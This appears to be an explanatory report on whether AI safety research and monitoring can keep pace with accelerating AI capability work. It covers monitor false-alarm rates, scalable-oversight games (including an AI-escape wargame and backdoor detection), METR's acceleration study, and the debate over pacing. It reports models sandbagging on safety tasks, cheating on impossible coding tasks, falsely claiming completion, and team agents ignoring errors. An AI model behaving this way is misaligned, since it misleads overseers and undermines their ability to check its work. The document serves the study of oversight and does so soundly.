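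The same decline in human review may be happening at AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80% of the changes that had no trace of AI, and that share stayed steady. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for differences between contributors. The review rate fell most clearly for contributors who run many agents, from about 50% in early 2024 to less than 30%. These contributors already got less review than others before they had agents, so AI explains only part of the difference. Public code may also be a poor guide to what companies do with their private code.

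### Models that monitor other models

In automated monitoring, another AI model does most of the reading. The monitor receives the commands an agent sends to its tools and the results, sometimes along with the agent's written reasoning. It then allows an action, blocks it or refers it to a person. Taylor and colleagues say that using a language model this way is now common. The amount of monitoring needed is still proportional to deployment, so a is still 1, but a company can double its monitoring by adding compute, which is much quicker than recruiting and training reviewers.

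People still have to check the alarms, and the number of false alarms determines how many reviewers are needed. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the 50,000 hourly actions is dangerous, and that the monitor catches 89% of those but also flags 1% of harmless actions. Every hour it would catch four or five dangerous actions and raise about 500 false alarms. The company would again need about eight reviewers, and because fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real, the reviewers might well start dismissing alarms without looking. If the monitor flagged only 0.01% of harmless actions, there would be about five false alarms an hour, and one reviewer could investigate each alarm properly.

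Anthropic released figures on its own monitoring in September, along with its compute shares. Wheatley reports that it tracks this partly because agents now delegate dozens of separate tasks to other agents. Park's (2026) Korean-language summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, gives the results for August. The monitors covered 100% of agents' actions and blocked 0.002%, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the most used internal platform alone.

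These figures imply that people see very little of what the agents do. If each of the 30,000 agents took 50 actions an hour around the clock, the monitors would block about 5,000 actions a week. Fifty human reviews would cover 1% of the blocked actions and a far smaller share of the rest. The pace of 50 actions an hour is a guess, so the true share could be several times higher or lower.

Full coverage is still an achievement. OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring for the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But coverage measures only whether a monitor received an action. A block rate of 0.002% could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of their misbehaviour. According to Park, outsiders could check which is true if the company published how often its monitors detect known kinds of misbehaviour and let an independent group try to get past them.

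### When the monitored model is more capable

A monitor also has to understand what it is looking at, which may be difficult if the agent is more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes with this gap. They had language models play four games in which one model, the Guard, tries to catch or stop another, called Houdini. They then rated each model's skill in both roles with Elo scores, which chess players use:

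p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here p is the Guard's chance of winning, G is the Guard's score and H is Houdini's. If the scores are equal, the Guard wins half the time. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins about 9% of the time.

These scores measure skill at one game, which may rise faster or slower than general ability. Below a certain level of general ability, a model cannot play at all, and above a higher level, extra ability makes no difference. Engels and colleagues assume that skill rises linearly with general ability between those two levels. If it rises faster for the Guard than for Houdini, oversight gets easier as both models improve.

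Their calculations cover a chain of overseers. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the target. Every link has to work, so a chain of four links that each work 85% of the time would work only 52% of the time. The last column of the table gives the chance of success when the target is 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability, measured by how often people prefer one model's answers to another's.

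| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains more from greater ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | The Guard, slightly | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping, in a role-play | The Guard | 9.4% |

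The chance of success falls further as the gap widens. Wargames has the lowest rate even though only the Guard benefits from greater ability, which suggests that Houdini starts with a large advantage.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. They come from fitted lines, and the Guard sometimes did better in the actual games than those lines suggest. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers won little more than half their games against the weakest inspectors. Stronger models were more likely to write a flaw that worked, but no better at hiding it. The games were also simple, and the models are now well out of date. The differences between games are more useful, because they suggest a company can make oversight easier by choosing arrangements that favour the overseer, as Debate does.

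A company can also keep the gap small by using its newest model as the monitor, but this costs more and the two models may share blind spots. This approach would not stop models from becoming harder to monitor, a trend that Taylor and colleagues found.

### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

A monitor that checks each action separately can miss a fault that no single agent caused. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both was impossible because catching 95% of the cases among the 100 test patients would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose how to balance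 safety against cost.

In each team, a project manager agent divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmer agents did one part each. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. But in a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company could not have predicted how safely a team would behave from the model's general ability or from its results on another task.

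Much of the sepsis gap came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover the error, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Srinivasan and colleagues estimated that these differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap. The same differences explained the gap in the news task much less well.

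Teams did not consistently improve when agents reviewed one another's work, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat also gave mixed results. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished product, with permission to change any part of it. This brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task for every model, and on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6.

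The experiments used only Anthropic's models, and another model judged from the transcripts whether agents had avoided responsibility. The tasks also forced a trade-off between safety and business goals, which many real jobs do not. Even so, a company could monitor every action of all nine agents and find nothing to block while the team built a program that misses most sepsis cases. Somebody has to check the result of the whole team's work, which more checks of individual steps would not do. The remedy requires few extra agents, since one responsible agent served a team of nine.

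### What incident counts can measure

Another approach is to count how often AI causes harm, instead of measuring how much it is monitored. The best-known count comes from the AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026) describes as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports. The cybersecurity site RockCyber, citing the 2026 AI Index, reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. That is a rise of 55%, or a doubling time of about 19 months.

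The database has grown faster this year. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 108 new entries from November 2025 to January 2026. Judging by the entry numbers, editors added another 109 from February to April. Atherton (2026) counted 148 from May to July, 36% more than in the previous quarter. However, these counts are based on when editors added the entries, and some of the events were much older. The latest batch includes a collection of reports from Kosovo and a number of self-driving car incidents that editors had gathered. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) also notes that the totals for past years keep changing.

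Even a perfect list of reported incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous to use. With continuous growth rates:

growth in reported incidents = growth in use + growth in incidents per use + growth in the share reported

If AI use tripled in 2025 and the share of incidents reported stayed the same, a 55% rise in reported incidents would mean that incidents per use fell by almost half. If use tripled but the share reported halved because journalists lost interest, incidents per use would have risen by about 4%. No public source has reliable figures for either use or the share reported, so AI could have become safer or more dangerous per use. Total harm may still be rising in both cases.

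The counts are also of little use for tracking agents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* finds that about half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, video or voices. The share of incidents that people cause deliberately has increased every year since 2021, while the share due to a system's lack of ability or robustness has fallen. Much of the rise in incidents is therefore probably deepfakes and fraud, which better monitoring of agents inside companies would not prevent. A simple count also gives one fake video the same weight as an attack by hundreds of agents.

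Companies' own logs could provide a better measure because they record how many actions agents take as well as how many go wrong. Anthropic's block rate of 0.002%, for instance, does not rise just because its staff run more agents. But the rate also changes when the monitor gets better or worse, so nobody could tell from the trend whether a company's agents were becoming safer unless the company also published its monitor's detection rate.

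## Whether AI can speed up safety research

The number of technical safety researchers grows by at most about a quarter a year, so safety capacity can grow much faster only if each person gets far more done. The obvious way to achieve that is to give much of the research to AI, which frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls the AI companies' main alignment strategy. The case for it has four premises:

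- AI greatly speeds up research whose results someone can check quickly.
- Enough safety research is of that kind.
- Companies will spend AI labour on safety research as well as on capability research.
- People can tell good results from bad ones.

Even if AI does speed up safety research, safety could still fall further behind, because capability research may gain more.

### METR's study of Anthropic

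The best evidence that AI speeds up research comes from capability work. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic from the inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though the companies give it access and free tokens.

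METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this estimate and would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

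METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

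Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but readers cannot verify this finding. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of METR's team discussed a role at Anthropic and received an offer. That person declined it, and a colleague without the conflict of interest reviewed their work.

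Anthropic's public risk report, published in August, estimated that AI was making research less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version read by METR was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but the company considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

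### How much faster the researchers work

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, but she took no part in the study and has not seen the redacted evidence. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic says in its share-sale prospectus only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

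In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra also argues that doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more training compute. Let s be the share that used to come from software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, total progress can double only if software improves faster by a factor of:

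(1 + s) / s

This is 2.5 if s is two thirds and 3 if s is a half, which matches Cotra's estimate of roughly 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain. Software research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast, which is the square of the software figure. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra settles on a speed-up of about ten today, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. If safety researchers became ten times as fast at every task, the two years of sequential work in the earlier example would take about ten weeks.

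Thomas Kwa (2026), also at METR, had reached a much lower figure in July. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did not help with the other half. Under these assumptions, a standard economic model gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI probably helps most with the least important code. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

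Kwa's estimate is four months older than Cotra's and deliberately leaves out any help with thinking, writing or planning, so both could be right. They also define the target differently. Using Tadepalli's weights for labour and compute, Kwa calculates that overall research speed doubles when researchers speed up about 3.5 times. Cotra counts training compute separately and allows for ideas becoming harder to find, so the same doubling requires researchers to speed up about ten times.

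Cotra points out that tenfold is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. But such reports are weak evidence. Kwa recalls a METR trial in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's sample size and framing, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

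Others disagree about the cause and how surprising the result is. Tadepalli argues that R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but research also uses compute for experiments. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) accepts METR's conclusion and calls it unsurprising, since the companies had been saying much the same. Mowshowitz was more surprised that METR had not expected it. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's low expectations make it less likely that its staff found only what they were looking for.

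Mowshowitz also explains why outsiders could have missed the acceleration. If the graph includes only released models, one can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the graph also includes the unreleased models, which safety researchers outside the company cannot use.

### Which safety research AI can do

METR's result is about capability research, and mostly about tasks with clear answers. Safety research also includes work that is much harder to check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts the field by how people judge the results.

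Researchers judge "number-go-up" work by whether a measurement improved, such as how often a model cheats or how many attacks it resists. In "normal science", experiments can support or refute an explanation, as they do in biology, but there is no single score to improve. Carlsmith puts much of today's alignment research in this category, including experiments in which models trained to write insecure code also misbehaved in other ways. People can evaluate "conceptual research" only by thinking about its arguments and debating them. Examples include describing a danger that does not exist yet and deciding whether a large body of evidence shows that a model is safe.

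Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental work. Researchers can copy a model, change it and look inside it, which nobody can do with a human brain. The experiments run at computer speed and often need less compute than capability research. Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research, because people have a poor record of agreeing on what is right in fields such as philosophy and futurism.

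*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, is more doubtful. It distinguishes "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not, and argues that alignment research contains more fuzzy tasks than capability research does. A capability researcher can train a model and run a benchmark, but an alignment researcher who wants to know whether a powerful model will do something terrible in use cannot safely let it try. The alignment researcher has to test something else, such as honesty in artificial situations, and judge how much the result reveals about the model's behavior in use.

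Even tasks that look well defined can require such judgements. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up each situation and how to interpret an ambiguous reply.

In its November update, METR tested AI models on two tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, the models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both results matter for safety research, because designing evaluations is a large part of it and conceptual research mostly requires judging arguments. Sayash Kapoor was not surprised, and said researchers need to do much more work to understand how models perform on open-ended tasks. Both tests used public models, and being useful to METR's staff is a demanding standard that many human proposals might also fail to meet.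 But the same update, by Kinniment and colleagues, found rapid improvement on tasks with checkable answers, so weak models alone are unlikely to explain the poor results on these two tasks.

AI agents do better when a person has already chosen what to measure. Bowkis and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2026) in which agents tried to improve an alignment metric, and give "performance gap recovered" as an example of such a metric. It measures how well a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor, which matters because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. If the supervisor scores 60 on a test and the strong model would score 80 with perfect supervision, the gap is 20 points. A strong model that scores 75 after learning from the weak supervisor has recovered 15 of them, or 75%. An agent can try many training methods and see immediately which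 raises the number. The safety project that nine agents carried out for about $18,000 of compute suggests that such work can also be cheap. But somebody still has to judge whether a method that works in a small experiment will work on a much more capable model.

### Why the same tool can widen the gap

Suppose AI does some of the work in a field ten times faster and leaves the rest to people at their old speed. If f is the share of the work that AI can do, research as a whole speeds up by:

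1 / ((1 − f) + f/10)

With f = 0.8, a project that used to need 100 days takes 28, because AI reduces 80 of the days to eight and people still need the other 20. Research then goes 3.6 times faster. With f = 0.5, AI reduces 50 days to five and people still need the other 50, so the project takes 55 days and research goes only 1.8 times faster. If capability research has the higher f and safety research the lower one, the same tool speeds up capability research about twice as much. Both values of f are illustrative.

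A faster tool makes the difference larger:

| Speed-up on the work AI can do | Research with f = 0.8 | Research with f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 times faster | 1.8 times faster |
| 100 times | 4.8 times faster | 2.0 times faster |
| Unlimited | 5 times faster | 2 times faster |

If AI can speed up only half of the research work (f = 0.5), even an infinitely fast tool can at most double the speed of research. Raising f to 0.8 with the slower tool would speed up research far more.

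The formula assumes that every project needs a fixed mix of tasks. But researchers can do more of the tasks that AI speeds up, such as running ten experiments where they used to run one. In the model that Kwa used for code, which allows for this, a tenfold speed-up would raise output 6.3 times in capability research (f = 0.8) and 3.2 times in safety research (f = 0.5). Both gains are larger than under the formula, but capability research still gains about twice as much as safety research.

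Limited compute could narrow the gap, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. With Tadepalli's weights, making capability researchers 3.6 times faster roughly doubles the pace of their research if compute stays the same. Safety research may depend less on compute. If its labour had a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.55, again only as an illustration, making safety researchers 1.8 times faster would speed up their research about 1.6 times. The gap would then shrink from a factor of two to about 1.25.

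Even the smaller gain could be enough in favourable conditions. In the earlier example, where the number of deployed systems triples every year, output per safety researcher has to rise by 24% a year if a = 0.5. If researchers worked 1.8 times faster, they would keep up for almost three years. If a = 1, the same speedup would be enough for about nine months. After that, safety research would need another improvement of the same kind.

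### A benchmark for safety research

One way to raise f is to train and test models on safety research directly. In November, frmsaul proposed a large benchmark, provisionally called AISafetyResearchBench, made up of tasks with a numerical score to improve. Examples include finding a flaw deliberately hidden in a model, making a model resist attempts to bypass its safeguards, and solving puzzles about a network's internals. AuditBench and SAEScientist-Bench already cover parts of the field, but frmsaul knows of no large, widely used benchmark for safety research. Capability research already has several, and some data companies sell training tasks for it.

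A good benchmark would show researchers which tasks they can safely delegate and to which model. It could also reveal when a new model is unexpectedly bad at safety research. It would give companies a public ranking to compete on, which frmsaul thinks would make them buy more training tasks for safety work. At least two small companies already specialise in supplying such tasks.

A benchmark needs answers that a program can score, so the proposal would mainly improve the work that is already easiest to automate, as Carlsmith's categories suggest. frmsaul accepts this and argues that people would then have more time to choose metrics, think about threats and interpret surprising results. If those jobs take half of all research time, safety research can at most double in speed until AI learns to do them too, as in the previous table. High scores might also reflect general capability, as Ren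 and colleagues found with other safety benchmarks. That would matter less here, since the benchmark is meant to find models that can do the work, but a rising score would then be poor evidence that companies had tried harder on safety.

Some of the skills would also help capability research. frmsaul is not very worried about this, because capability research already gets so much talent and money that a little extra help would make hardly any difference.

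### Whether companies will spend AI labour on safety

A model that can do safety research can usually do capability research too, and the company decides which kind to assign it. The only available measurement, from a week in July, put safety's share of Anthropic's research compute at about 6%. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capability and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that check midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The company's own estimate therefore lacks outside confirmation, though the dropped check does not show that safety's share was low.

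If capability research gains twice as much from AI as safety research does, a company could make up the difference by doubling the share of resources it gives to safety, for example from 6% to 12%. That assumes twice the resources produce twice the results. Extra AI agents may produce less than that if the same few people have to read all their work.

Companies have commercial reasons to solve some of the same problems. Carlsmith points out that a model that flatters its users or cheats on tests is a nuisance in capability research and in any business that wants to automate skilled work. Firms that want AI to cure cancer will need ways to judge research that can't be scored automatically, and safety researchers could use those methods too.

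Carlsmith sees two weaknesses in this argument. Companies may automate AI research long before they automate biology, so the methods may arrive when little time is left. Companies may also be unable to get good judgement from models until training on checkable tasks has made the models very capable in general. By then, the models might be able to deceive the people checking them.

Even if companies are willing to use AI to speed up safety research, shortages could make the plan fail. Alignment is a young field, so models have few examples of excellent work to learn from and few experts to correct them. Somebody also has to do the tedious work of building the right software and training tasks. Carlsmith considers these practical failures extremely serious and offers no solution beyond doing the work and allowing enough time for it.

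### Telling good results from bad ones

In capability research, a team usually discovers a wrong result when a training run fails, and then has to start again. Carlsmith notes that a company may not get a second attempt after a flawed safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues argue from this difference that, even if models don't sabotage the research, honest mistakes alone could lead a company to release a dangerous model believing it was safe.

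They consider a plan in which people and today's AI agents work out how to align the next model. If the evidence is good enough, that model joins the research on its successor, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the chance that the new model is secretly pursuing its own aims. A mistake in one assessment can therefore affect every later one.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find than human ones. Training rewards a model for work that human judges approve, so the errors that remain tend to be those the judges miss. Some will be errors no person would make. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents also produce more work than people can read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.

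Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a large number of studies by them may provide much less evidence than it seems to. Suppose evaluators initially see a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and none provides any evidence if the assumption is wrong. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly 50 times higher, even though every study was done competently.

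Some current errors are easier to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite system cards in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. These tests were deliberately hard, and researchers could find the cheating because they knew the tasks were impossible, whereas nobody knows in advance whether an unsolved research problem can be solved.

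Carlsmith agrees that evaluation is a central difficulty but thinks people have more ways to deal with it. Besides reading a piece of research, they can examine the process that produced it. A police officer may believe a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one. Similarly, researchers could estimate how far to trust an agent's work on the hardest problems by training it on the easiest ones and testing whether its honesty and skill carry over to moderately hard ones that people can still check. Other AI systems can help by breaking an argument into parts or debating whether it is right.

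Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first and using large amounts of it to improve these methods, so that people can then trust AI with conceptual research. The goal is an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith thinks people can probably build such an AI without major new conceptual advances, and that it would be much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that starting with experimental research avoids the problem, because even that research ends in a judgement about what all the experiments mean. Carlsmith concedes that this judgement is partly conceptual but expects people to be able to make it themselves.

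Both sides propose experiments that could help settle this. Researchers could take a recent discovery in string theory that is missing from a model's training data and ask physicists from other fields to reproduce it with the model's help. If the physicists usually succeed, non-experts can get reliable work from an AI with more expertise than they have. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that one team tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The share of errors found would directly measure how far people can trust automated research.

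This becomes harder if a model deliberately does bad work. According to frmsaul, OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was sandbagging on safety research tasks, meaning that it did worse than it could. OpenAI caught it, which is somewhat reassuring, but a company can recognise sandbagging only if it has some idea of how well the model could have done. Carlsmith sees three possibilities for dealing with scheming. Developers may find that the models they need don't scheme, they may learn to detect and prevent scheming, or they may try to get good research out of a scheming model anyway. Carlsmith calls the last possibility quite scary, because people would have to judge every result without trusting the model that produced it.

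Carlsmith nevertheless thinks the plan has a real chance and that developers should try extremely hard to make it work. The AI Futures Project is much less hopeful. Its *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls the companies' plans for accelerating safety research with AI "nebulous". Even with that help, the group does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system. It expects making the risk very small to take many years of slower progress.

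## Slowing capability research so that safety work can catch up

Companies could also narrow the gap by slowing capability research. This approach, which supporters call pacing, helps only if safety work continues during the delay, researchers can use the extra time, and rivals don't build the same dangerous systems in the meantime.

Slowing capability research gives safety researchers time for work that hiring more people cannot speed up. In the earlier example based on Soares's argument, a problem needs two years of sequential work and 100 researcher-years of work that can be divided among people. If dangerous models are two years away, no number of researchers can finish in time. With three years, 100 researchers can. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that even if AI does most or all of the alignment work, the amount of time it has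 still matters.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, especially wants people to be able to slow capability research if stronger evidence of danger appears. Some opponents accept that human survival might realistically depend on such restraint, and Carlsmith thinks their position amounts to a plan to die if it does.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In September, about two months after the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. His second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet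 with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks this made little sense at the time because researchers had no good use for the delay. Models could not yet act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

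This argument is stronger for experiments than for other work. Nobody in 2023 could have studied how hundreds of agents plan an attack. But if Soares is right that some theory takes many years to develop, an earlier delay would have helped theorists, and it would also have given legislators more time.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, without halting training or technical progress. Anthropic has committed to hosting embedded evaluators, who would confirm that it takes this time. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would support them, because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

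In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned part of this into an outline for legislation. The outline includes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models improve the next generation of models. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

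### Calls for a full stop

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 km/h would not be enough, because the driver does not know where the edge is. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), written after Amodei's second essay, changes the slower speed from 50 to 85 km/h. The comparison is persuasive if developers will get no warning before a catastrophe. If they will see smaller accidents first, as Garriga-Alonso expects, slowing down gives them more time to react.

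The AI Futures Project also wants a pause in AI R&D as soon as possible. The group thinks safety requires many years of slower progress, and Lifland argues that the US lead over China is far shorter than that. A US slowdown would therefore have to lead to an international one. The group hopes that a pause would convince China the US was serious and make a deal easier to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, US companies would resume work, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

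Supporters of a pause disagree about whether one company should stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause but objects to people who campaign mainly for companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

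*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a more limited version, in which one company would stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its competitors did not follow. The company could define the pause by its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with other companies. The plan addresses all the conditions for a useful delay, since safety work would get more people and rivals could gain only a limited lead. But the company would have to decide how long to wait for its rivals, probably with unclear evidence about what they were doing.

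### Objections to slowing down

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the US should develop AI as fast as possible but not release unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Huang regards safety as an engineering problem. He thinks a company that doubts its system is reliable should postpone the release and fix the system, while the rest of the industry carries on. Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), a Chinese-language report on a September conference, adds that Huang opposes new regulation because markets and product liability law already punish faulty products.

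A slowdown would give companies less reason to buy Nvidia's chips, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. It works well for a fault that is harmless until release and that a company can find before then, but poorly for the Hugging Face attack, which happened while OpenAI was testing a model it never meant to release.

Others worry that slowing down would mean losing a race. US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei's first essay, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). China, which would have to join any global agreement, has called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. There has been some cooperation since then. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting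 AI incidents.

Carlsmith favours trying hard to make restraint possible but takes the obstacles seriously. Training and running frontier models requires many chips from a specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control. Improvements in algorithms are much harder to detect or prevent, and they let any chips that governments don't control do more. Suppose a secret project has 1% of the compute it needs to train a dangerous model, and better algorithms cut the amount needed by two-thirds each year. The project would have enough after a little over four years. An agreement could therefore gain several years without being a permanent solution.

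An agreement that stops progress would also be easier to design than one that lets safety research continue and allows new models once they are safe. To judge whether a model is safe, international inspectors would probably have to see companies' algorithms, which countries may refuse to share. Carlsmith is most concerned that an international system would concentrate power over AI in too few hands, or that democracies would unwisely let authoritarian states catch up. A badly run slowdown could also provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

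Another objection is that companies should not decide the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and opposes trusting the industry to regulate itself. Amodei answers that a leading company can start a "race to the top", because competitors copy practices that help it attract staff and customers, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade-off, because Anthropic's example pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety standards that are still far too low.

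### Six weeks, or two to three days

Anthropic has taken two steps on its own that slow its capability research. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, and that no particular security incident had prompted it. In what it calls an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.

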